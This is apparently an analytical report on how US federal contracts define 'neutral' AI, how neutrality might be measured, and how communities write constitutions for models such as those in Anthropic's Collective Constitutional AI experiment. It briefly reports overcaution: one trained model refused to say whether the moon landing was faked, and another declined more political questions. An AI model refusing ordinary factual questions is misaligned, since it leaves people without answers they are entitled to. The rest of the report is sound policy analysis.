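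Each agency writes its own contract terms, and these can change what "neutral" means. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause that a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This clause applies to the model's behavior, whatever the developer intended, while Trump's order bans intentional judgements. Many chatbots lean left, and their developers may not have intended this, so a model could satisfy the order's ban and still violate the department's clause.

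The department's wording is also hard to combine with truth-seeking. If an employee asks whether vaccines cause autism, an accurate answer disfavours a viewpoint.

### How the purchasing clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published two drafts of its own clause before issuing a final version.

GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, called diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma. Trump's order had done the same, but Vought's memorandum had not. The draft left out the order's exception for judgements that users request or can readily find out about so, read literally, it would have banned a disclosed slant as well as a hidden one.

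GSA's next draft, issued in June, dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but was stricter, requiring contractors to "ensure" neutrality instead of making commercial efforts towards it (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). According to the law firm Venable (2026), the ban now listed training data selection, fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts, which are most of the ways to steer a model.

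Developers can't build a model without making choices of this kind. ACT (2026), a technology trade body, asked GSA to clarify that the ban didn't cover ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data. Other companies objected that they sell access to models they didn't make. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule, and that a coalition of contractors wrote that firms in this position generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality.

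GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, effective 19 October. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) describes how much of the earlier language GSA had removed.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make commercial efforts to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
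| Names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Bans building in partisan judgements | Yes | Yes, with a list of methods | No |
| Government can run its own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of removing a model after termination | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays up to a limit set in advance | Vendor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and the agency can suspend a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will reports that contractors must also hand over documents about the two principles on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, welcomed the changes as a sign that the requirement was unworkable, but noted that GSA could make only limited changes while the executive order remained in force.

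### The Pentagon's templates

Three weeks later, the Pentagon put the principles back into its own contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo with three templates. Officials use the first to choose which documents a vendor must supply, the second to tell bidders about them, and the third to write the contract. Military offices can adapt the wording to the purchase. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to violate the principles.

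A single output is weak evidence of a slant, so a contractor that received a notice could run the prompt a hundred times and report how often the suspect answer appeared. The contractor and the government would then need to agree on what counts as slanted and how often a slanted answer is acceptable.

In an earlier and more ambitious memo, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for buying AI. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on procurement law, criticises him for leaving that criterion undefined. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, similarly worries that officials could apply the broad language of the October templates unevenly, which could deter smaller companies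 because they are less able to absorb the risk.

### Has anyone lost a contract over neutrality?

It is unclear whether any agency has refused or ended a contract because a model wasn't neutral. The government's best-known break with an AI company had a different stated cause. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. GSA then ended the agreement through which all three branches of government could buy Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026).

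Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic* quotes Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, as saying he didn't want weapons makers to use a model with "this policy bias". He was talking about Anthropic's views on military uses, not about whether its model favours a party. His remark still shows how easily an official could describe a disagreement with a vendor as a fault in the vendor's model.

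TechTarget's *The ethical implications of Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon* reports that in March a federal judge blocked the government's actions against Anthropic and called them illegal retaliation for protected speech. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that by October Anthropic was asking a full appeals court to rehear its challenge.

### The argument that models were already steered

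Trump's order presents the rule as a way to undo steering by companies. It gives three examples without naming the models. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. Another model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third answered that a user shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

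The first example matches Google's Gemini, which produced such pictures in early 2024. Google paused the feature and admitted that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense. This is good evidence for the administration's case, because a company deliberately pushed a model towards a social goal and got historically false pictures. The left lean of ordinary chatbots also supports the case, although much of it may be unintended.

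The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion make models less accurate. The order adds that the government should hesitate to regulate private products but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truth to an agenda. A buyer does have more freedom than a regulator, and an official who uses a model to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule has good reason to want one that won't favour a party.

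### A list of ideological concepts

The difficulty is what the order counts as ideological. Its definition of "DEI" includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds, both of which nearly everyone opposes. It also includes the "incorporation" of five concepts: critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

These concepts differ. Psychologists study and argue about unconscious bias, while systemic racism is an explanation of racial inequality that many social scientists accept and many conservatives reject. "Incorporation" can also mean either explaining an idea or endorsing it.

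Suppose an employee asks why Black Americans have less wealth on average than white Americans. A model would be taking a side if it presented systemic racism as the only cause, or if it left out the well-documented history of housing discrimination. A cautious vendor might still prefer the omission, since the order doesn't list any right-wing idea that the vendor could be penalized for if its model repeated it.

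Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sees the same danger in GSA's final clause. She told Will that testing for bias is reasonable, but that "ideological content" means different things to different people and could become code for content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political abuse, though still some. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), from CBCF, a foundation linked to Black members of Congress, calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

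The order's general wording would also cover xAI's apparent changes to Grok's answers on gender, but its list and examples give officials no reason to look for such changes. A defender could answer that the order lists the bias people had found and doesn't need to include an opposite example. This is less convincing because the Grok changes suggest that the problem exists on both sides.

"Neutral" has some of the features Gallie found in contested concepts, since people use it as praise but disagree about which of its parts matters most. One person may care most that a model is accurate, another that it gives both parties equal space, and a third that it avoids politics. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* cites a Stanford paper that calls true political neutrality in AI impossible. Even if it is impossible, some models are less one-sided than others,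 and a buyer can reasonably prefer them.

### Who writes the test

Both Vought's memorandum and the Department of Energy's clause mention prompt pairs. A tester sends a model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for a speech in favour of a Republican tax plan and one for a speech in favour of a Democratic plan. If the model writes one speech but refuses the other, or fills it with warnings, it has treated the two sides differently.

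The order's second example is a prompt pair of this kind. People who think the requests are equivalent will count the model's refusal to celebrate white people as bias, but those who associate pictures celebrating white people with white supremacist propaganda may say the requests aren't equivalent. A prompt-pair test can't settle this disagreement because the tester has to decide whether the requests are equivalent before writing the pair.

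In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticises Vought's memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. GSA's March draft proposed keeping the agency's own tests secret, and its June draft proposed revealing them only when the agency used biased output as grounds for acting against a contractor. Secrecy makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass the tests, but it also prevents the public from seeing what the government counts as neutral.

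### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes letting the people who disagree decide what counts as neutral. On a controversial question, a model would give the answer that as many people as possible on each side approve, with the same share approving on each side. People approve an answer if they think it fairly includes their perspective, even if they disagree with it or prefer another. Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, calls this "maximum equal approval" and bases it on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in terms that all the main participants can accept.

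He rejects two simpler standards. Objectivity isn't enough, because someone can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. A rule that models must never change anyone's mind would be worse, because a model trained to have no effect on people's votes would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone.

For example, suppose an official asks whether racism in the United States is systemic, and a model could give three answers:

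- **Answer 1** says that it is, and cites gaps in wealth and prison sentences.
- **Answer 2** says that people disagree, and gives each side one sentence.
- **Answer 3** sets out each side's best evidence and explains that they differ over how far today's gaps come from present discrimination, past discrimination or other causes.

A survey then asks people on each side whether each answer fairly includes their view. The figures are invented.

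| | Approval among people who say yes | Approval among people who say no | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Answer 2 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Answer 3 | 70% | 62% | 62% |

If approval must be exactly equal, Answer 2 wins, even though both sides like Answer 3 better. That would be a strange result. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which suggests a better rule:

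score = the lowest approval on any side

Answer 3 wins under this rule, with 62%. Exact equality would be impractical anyway, because a survey of 400 people on each side has a margin of error of about five points.

Counting the sides separately protects the smaller one. If 70% of the public said yes and 30% said no, Answer 1 would have 69% approval overall and Answer 3 about 68%, so Answer 1 would win a simple popularity test even though four-fifths of the minority consider it unfair.

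Stray tried his idea on the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. He had a small Llama model write one answer that leaned towards no, one that leaned towards yes, and one that gave arguments for both. He expected the third to do best but didn't survey anyone. On a question this bitter, he thinks the best answer might get approval from only 20% of each side, because people who feel strongly about an issue tend to see even careful reporting as hostile.

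Surveying people about every possible answer is impossible, so Stray suggests training a model to predict which answers they would approve of, and he is optimistic that language models can do this. But models that exaggerate the distance between parties could underestimate how many people on each side would accept a balanced answer.

### When one side rejects the facts

The method works badly when one side denies something well established. Suppose someone asks who won the 2020 presidential election. An answer that names Joe Biden and explains that courts rejected the claims of fraud might win approval from 90% of people who accept the result and 25% of those who don't. An answer that treats the result as an open question might get 45% approval from each group. Maximum equal approval would then select the misleading answer.

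Stray expects accuracy to survive because people who value it will disapprove of inaccurate answers. In this example, their disapproval lowers approval on their side from 90% to 45%, but the misleading answer still wins. A developer could prevent this by removing any answer that contradicts established facts before comparing approval. Somebody would have to decide which facts are established, though, and the sides often disagree about that.

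He discusses a milder case, the shape of the earth, where he thinks a model shouldn't hedge in every answer but should include the best arguments for a flat earth when the user believes in one. The default answer would then depend on who is asking, and chatbots already adjust too readily to their users' opinions. The proposal also fits poorly with his view that everyone who asks which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to should get the same answer, whatever language they use.

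Someone must also decide which groups count as sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks a test might handle only three to five groups. An adversary could make a fringe view look popular by flooding the training data. Grouping people into sides can also hide disagreements within them, such as between populist and libertarian conservatives over tariffs.

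Scoring by the least satisfied side could also let a well-organised group move the answer in its direction by withholding approval. Surveying a random sample would make this harder than letting activists vote, but wouldn't prevent it on issues where party leaders tell supporters what to think.

Maximum equal approval is still more precise than anything in the federal contracts, because it specifies whom to ask and what to ask them. It seems best suited to value questions that no fact would settle, such as whether the government should pay mothers to stay at home.

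### Models that read the same policy differently

Government officials are more likely to have a model summarise a bill or compare proposals than to ask for its opinion, and a model can influence them through what it leaves out. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) examines how commercial models read policies about AI. The study gave each model the same instructions and the same scoring guide, which experts had helped to write. The models divided their attention among five subjects: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, competition between companies, and economic resilience. The study used 91 policies and then checked the results on 883 more documents.

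Grok tended to treat a policy as being about a single subject, giving that subject more than 70% of the weight, and more than 80% over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy. Like Grok, the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi often gave a subject no weight.

One of the documents was a Biden administration rule, since revoked, on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it as a national security document when asked simply what it was about. When given the detailed guide, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance duties and audits, while Grok still described it mainly as an export control.

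This doesn't show that Grok was wrong about policies in general, since some do have one main purpose, and the guide reflects its writers' idea of a good analysis. Carvão and colleagues can't say whether the differences come from training, system prompts or chance variation between runs, though they suspect a mixture. But the same pattern appeared in both sets of documents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

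A prompt-pair test would probably miss such differences, because a model could treat Republican and Democratic requests identically and still omit every civil rights provision in a bill, without writing anything partisan or false. To find such omissions, an agency would have to give several models documents its staff already know and check what each model leaves out.

Carvão and colleagues advise agencies to record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked the results, because an update can change how a model interprets text. The Department of Energy requires vendors to repeat their checks every year, and GSA's final clause gives vendors seven days to report a material change that makes bias materially worse. A vendor that tests only for partisan bias might not notice that the new version of its model had stopped mentioning audits.

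## Who decides what a community's model says

Federal officials defined neutrality for their contracts, and companies or church networks wrote most of the rubrics for Christian values. A group that wants its members to decide can have them write a constitution, which is a list of principles in plain language that a developer uses to train or instruct a model. Members can also steer a model by rating its answers, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the choices of paid raters.

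### The experiment with 1,000 Americans

Anthropic was already training its Claude models on a constitution that its own staff had compiled. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public control of technology, to see what the public would write instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

A survey company recruited 1,002 people who resembled US adults in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because the company's tools didn't allow it. They also admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since participants in trial runs without this filter had submitted nonsense. The researchers assumed the filter would do little harm because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing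 of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about AI and discussing it, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in the subject.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and required 30 votes before anyone could add another. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

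The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, meaningless, repetitive or impossible to carry out through training, which left 275. Some removals were debatable. Anthropic's post on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives the example of a proposal to restrict AI for people with a criminal record.

To find statements with broad support, Polis grouped participants by how they had voted. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

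score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other, which stops a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement scores 0.38 if 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with it, and 0.64 if 80% of both groups do.

The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723, which requires just over 85% agreement in each group if the groups agree equally. The organisers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, rather than deciding how much agreement was enough. The same cutoff would be much stricter in a community divided into more groups. With five groups, a statement would need about 94% agreement in each.

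*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the smaller group could block a statement. But a minority too small to form its own group had no such protection.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers, which produced 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." A few principles, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or "least scary", give a model very little guidance.

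Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one written by the public and the other by Anthropic's staff. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models scored about the same in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists are sure the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

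The public's constitution didn't change the model's political lean. Both models matched liberals' survey answers slightly better than conservatives', although the public had asked for balance. The public's model did decline to answer more political questions.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had still not investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Anthropic also thinks it was probably wrong to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

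The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic added one principle from it, about respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution when it released Claude 3 in 2024.

### Communities that finished a constitution and then hardly used it

Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. Few communities have such help, so the Collective Intelligence Project left training out of its next project, Community Models. Members still propose principles, vote on them in Polis and keep the ones with support in every opinion group. A general model then compares each question with the resulting constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it.

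The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* reviews how this worked for three groups. One of them, a collective of Nigerian influencers, wanted an assistant that would warn them about privacy, misinformation and cultural offence, and suggest local solutions before foreign ones. Another, a group of Sri Lankan journalists, wanted one that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English.

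The third group, Second Life Project, consists of people returning from long prison sentences. Therapists who work for a parole department can tell parole agents what they hear, so members wanted somewhere safer to ask questions. According to the *Community Model Library*, where the groups describe their aims, its members tested existing chatbots with the case of someone on life parole in San Francisco who had been charged with drunk driving. Claude and ChatGPT gave much the same stock advice as the parole department. Under the group's constitution, the model should recommend contacting a lawyer before the parole officer.

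All three groups finished their constitutions, but the members who had written them often hardly used the resulting models. The review gives several reasons:

- Members could already get what they needed from an ordinary chatbot by writing a suitable prompt.
- They agreed easily on abstract values such as fairness, but found it harder to say what existing models got wrong.
- Most people use a chatbot alone, so a model that the community had shaped seemed less useful than asking ChatGPT.
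- The project had no clear plan for getting the finished models to people.

The review doesn't report how many members took part in each group or how many later used the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Nigerian constitution represents a wide range of influencers or a few enthusiasts.

The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that communities should write rules for systems that individuals can't steer themselves, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage software. This is a sensible lesson from the low use, although the project hasn't shown that the method works in such places. A dissatisfied influencer can use ChatGPT instead, but a pupil has to use the tutor her school chose. Pupils therefore need a say in its rules more than influencers do, and those who are outvoted will find it harder to avoid the result.

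### A church divided 60 to 40

Suppose a Protestant church offers its members an AI assistant, and a mother of small children asks it whether she should work full time. Sixty percent of the members believe she should stay at home while the children are young. The other 40%, along with the pastors, believe she and her husband are free to decide. The church could give the assistant any of five rules.

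| Rule | What the assistant tells her |
|---|---|
| Give the majority's view | Stay at home while the children are young. |
| Sample in proportion | Stay at home (in 60% of conversations), or decide freely with your husband (in 40%). |
| Describe both views | Most members would advise you to stay at home, but many think the choice is yours and your husband's. |
| Follow the clergy | Decide freely with your husband. |
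| Ask which strand she means | Would you like advice from members who favour staying at home, or from those who leave it to the couple? |

Under majority rule, dissenting members never hear their own view from an assistant that carries their church's name. Sampling looks fairer to them because their view appears as often as members hold it. But if everyone asks once, only 52% of members get the view they hold under sampling (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% under majority rule. The mother also doesn't know that chance decided which advice she received.

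If the assistant follows the clergy, it treats the majority as dissenters. They may accept this in a church that gives its pastors authority over such questions, but probably not in one where the congregation votes on them. The assistant treats the two sides most evenly if it describes both views, but some members who believe that God wants mothers at home will still object that it presents a duty as an option.

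A newcomer may mistake a single firm answer for a condition of membership, and leave over a question that divides the church. Sampling between the two answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, would confuse her most, because if she asked five times she would have a 91% chance of getting both (1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵). Asking which strand the user means would help a longstanding member, but a newcomer can't choose between strands she has never heard of unless the assistant explains them first.

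Under majority rule, an outsider who asks what the church believes would wrongly conclude that its members all agree. If the assistant followed the clergy, the outsider would learn the pastors' position but not that most members disagree with it. If it sampled answers in proportion to members' views, a single conversation would still mislead the outsider, though a researcher who asked a thousand times could work out the 60–40 split.

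By default, the assistant should probably describe both views, say roughly how many people hold each, and mention where the pastors stand. It could then offer more advice from whichever side the mother prefers. This makes the answer longer, and it works less well for a Catholic assistant on questions where official teaching binds members. On those questions, the assistant should give the teaching first and can add that many Catholics disagree.

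Under the 2023 scoring method, the church would also adopt neither side's advice. Suppose 95% of the majority and 10% of the minority want the assistant to tell mothers to stay at home. That is 61% of all members, enough to win an ordinary vote, but the consensus score is 0.095. If 88% of one side and 90% of the other want the assistant to describe both views, the score is 0.79, above Anthropic's cutoff.

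But the church might find no such compromise. In Anthropic's experiment, a statement that put the common good first and another that put individual liberty first both failed. The constitution therefore gave no instruction on the question, and the model's answer depended on the rest of its training. This is a serious weakness for a group with a contested label, because the questions its members disagree on most are often the ones that distinguish its schools. If a conservative group kept only the points its members agreed on, for example, its model's position on free trade and tariffs could come from the general model rather than from the group.

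### Keeping the losing side's wording

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such disagreements into the constitution by marking each principle as settled, contested or underdetermined. A principle is underdetermined when the constitution's drafters have deliberately left a question open, for instance because the law differs between the countries where people use the model. The paper discusses national models, with Denmark as its example, but a church could use the same method.

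A contested principle has a main wording and one or more minority wordings, with a record of who proposed each and why. To keep groups from marking everything as contested, Beltoft and colleagues require that a disagreement persist after informed discussion, belong to an identifiable part of the community rather than scattered individuals, and concern values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The church's disagreement about mothers would probably qualify. A dispute over whether day care harms children's health would not, because researchers can study the question.

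The same committee would draft every wording, so that the minority's is written as well as the majority's. Members could later adopt a minority wording, as judges sometimes adopt an earlier dissenting opinion. The record would also show whether one part of the community kept losing.

Beltoft and colleagues would let those who train and deploy the model decide how it handles a contested principle. The model could present the range of views, use the main wording unless an operator selects another, or refer the user to a person. This choice matters because a model that uses the main wording by default would give most users only the majority's view, even though minority wordings have the same standing in the document.

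An organised faction could try to take over the process. Beltoft and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 citizens who proposed principles and a committee of 50 that voted on them. Model developers held half of the seats, and randomly chosen citizens held the rest. A run succeeded if at least 90% of the adopted principles were harmless. When hostile citizens proposed harmful principles, at least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of citizens were hostile. Flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement was less dangerous, but it delayed legitimate proposals.

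The result depended heavily on the developers' seats, because the simulation assumed that every developer was honest. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were hostile, the median share of harmless principles was zero if developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, 58% if they held half, and 100% if they held three-quarters. In a church, the clergy would probably hold these seats. That would protect the constitution from a hostile faction only if the clergy could be trusted, and ordinary members would lose most of their power.

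The simulation also gave each principle a hidden label, harmful or harmless, which most honest voters recognised. Members of a divided church have no such label, and each side may sincerely regard the other's principle as the harmful one.

### What developers let an operator change

A church that uses another company's model is limited in what it can instruct the model to do, even if all its members agree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. The table is based on the October 2025 version.

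| Level | Who sets the instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI, and the operator for defaults |
| User | The user, or OpenAI as a default | OpenAI and the operator, and the user for defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI | OpenAI, the operator or the user, even by implication |

Root rules mostly forbid serious harm, such as help with weapons or violence. Political neutrality is a default that an operator can change. A church may tell the model to answer from the church's teaching, and a party may have it argue for the party's platform. But an operator may not present the model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which covers an earlier version of the spec.

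OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. They mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities, and the notes mention no change to this ranking.

An operator's instructions outrank a user's. If the church tells the model to give only the majority's view, the mother may not be able to get the other view by asking for it. OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects overly restrictive products to lose customers. That expectation is plausible for a shopping assistant but less so for a church or a school, whose members have other reasons to stay.

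Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinions, but operators can adjust this. They can also give Claude another name and personality, or restrict it to certain subjects. Neither operators nor users can override a short list of prohibitions, including one on helping with weapons capable of mass casualties.

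Anthropic also gives users some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A church could stop Claude from discussing the minority's view of working mothers, but Claude should still tell the mother that it can't discuss the matter. If she wrote that her husband was threatening to kill her, Claude should direct her to emergency help even if the church had told it to discuss only scripture.

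Anthropic's usage policy, a separate set of rules for customers, limits political uses. A September 2025 revision removed the blanket ban on campaign and lobbying material, but the policy still prohibits deceiving voters and targeting them individually. A party could build a chatbot to explain its platform, but not one that uses personal data to tailor messages to particular voters.

Company employees still write most of these limits. OpenAI says in its release notes that some changes in September 2025 came from a public consultation. Beltoft and colleagues compared Claude's constitution with their own criteria, such as whether readers can trace each principle to its source, and found important gaps. An operator that downloads an open-weight model can avoid a company's usage policy and remove many of the trained limits through fine-tuning, which leaves the operator's users with fewer guarantees.

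### Whether steering gives members a voice or their leaders more power

The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that the public should have a say in how chatbots behave, because chatbots will shape how people work and communicate. The rule about first calling a lawyer, which came from the people returning from prison, is good evidence for this. It drew on experience that the Project thinks an outside panel of experts was unlikely to have.

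In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that giving cultural groups more control over their customs often strengthens the older men who speak for them, at women's expense. Similarly, a pastor who controls an assistant's system prompt can have it repeat his view of working mothers in thousands of private conversations, with nobody present to disagree.

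Steering could also make a group more rigid. Amartya Sen warned in *Identity and Violence* (2006) against treating people as if they belonged to only one group. The mother may also be a nurse, a trade unionist and the family's main earner, but an assistant that answers her only as a member of her church leaves this out. A written rule might also preserve a view that members would otherwise abandon after talking to one another.

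Defenders can reply that leaders already speak for their groups in sermons and party platforms, and that a vote on a constitution gives ordinary members a power they didn't have. This is a good reply if the leaders don't also choose the voters, moderate the statements and write the final text. Anthropic's experiment shows how much those tasks can affect the result even when the organisers try to be neutral.

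Members can also leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends the authority of groups partly because their members are free to leave. Okin answered that women raised in restrictive groups may be the least able to leave. Giving up a chatbot is usually much easier than leaving a church, as people found when they went back to ordinary chatbots after writing community constitutions. Giving one up is harder for a pupil, a prisoner or anyone whose leaders would notice.

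Neither side has much direct evidence. In experiments, short conversations with one-sided chatbots have changed people's opinions, so an assistant could plausibly move a church's members towards one view. But those experiments didn't follow a community over time, and an assistant will have little effect on a community if few of its members use it.

A group with a contested label also has to decide who may vote. Anthropic could start with a fairly clear public, American adults. The organiser of a "Christian" constitution would have to decide whether Latter-day Saints can take part, and the organiser of a "feminist" one whether to recruit gender-critical feminists, trans-inclusive feminists or both. Any of these decisions could determine the result before anyone votes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that experiments with public input have already run into biased selection of participants,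 shifting opinions and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

### Naming the source of a label's content

No procedure can settle who the real conservatives or Christians are, but an operator could at least tell users whose version of conservatism or Christianity its model follows. In a policy memo, Anthropic says an advantage of constitutions is that developers can disclose the values behind a model in plain language. Beltoft and colleagues want a constitution to give the source of each principle and to state who wrote the document and for whom.

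For the divided church, a useful notice might read: "This answer follows a vote in March 2026, in which 310 of our 900 adult members took part. Of those, 60% voted in favour. Our pastors disagree." The notice should include turnout because, in this invented example, the 60% who voted in favour are 186 people, or about 21% of the adult members. A notice that said only "according to our church" would leave this out.

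Such a notice is easy to provide, and it would correct false impressions that come from the label alone. Conservatives could have judged Gab's Arya by its early instructions, for example, if the company had published them. Naming the source also lets two groups keep the same word, because "feminist, as our members voted in 2026" is a narrower claim than "feminist".

AI companies don't generally require products sold under a political or religious label to name their source. OpenAI commits to being open about important rules in its own products but only encourages outside developers to do the same. Anthropic lets operators keep a system prompt confidential, though Claude shouldn't deny having one. Requiring customers to name the source would close this gap without forcing a company to judge whether the label was correct.

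Disclosure has limits even when an operator is honest. A published constitution doesn't show how closely the model follows it, or what the underlying model adds on questions the constitution doesn't cover. The notice should therefore name the underlying model and its version, and the operator should publish sample answers to the questions that divide the group. Disclosure also doesn't reliably protect people from persuasion, since noticing a chatbot's bias made little difference in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues.

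A detailed record could also expose dissenters. In a small church, a note that the minority wording came from "mothers who work at the hospital" might identify three people. Operators should publish the arguments and the number of votes on each side but let members decide whether to attach their names. Second Life Project would need particular care because a parole agent could also read its constitution.
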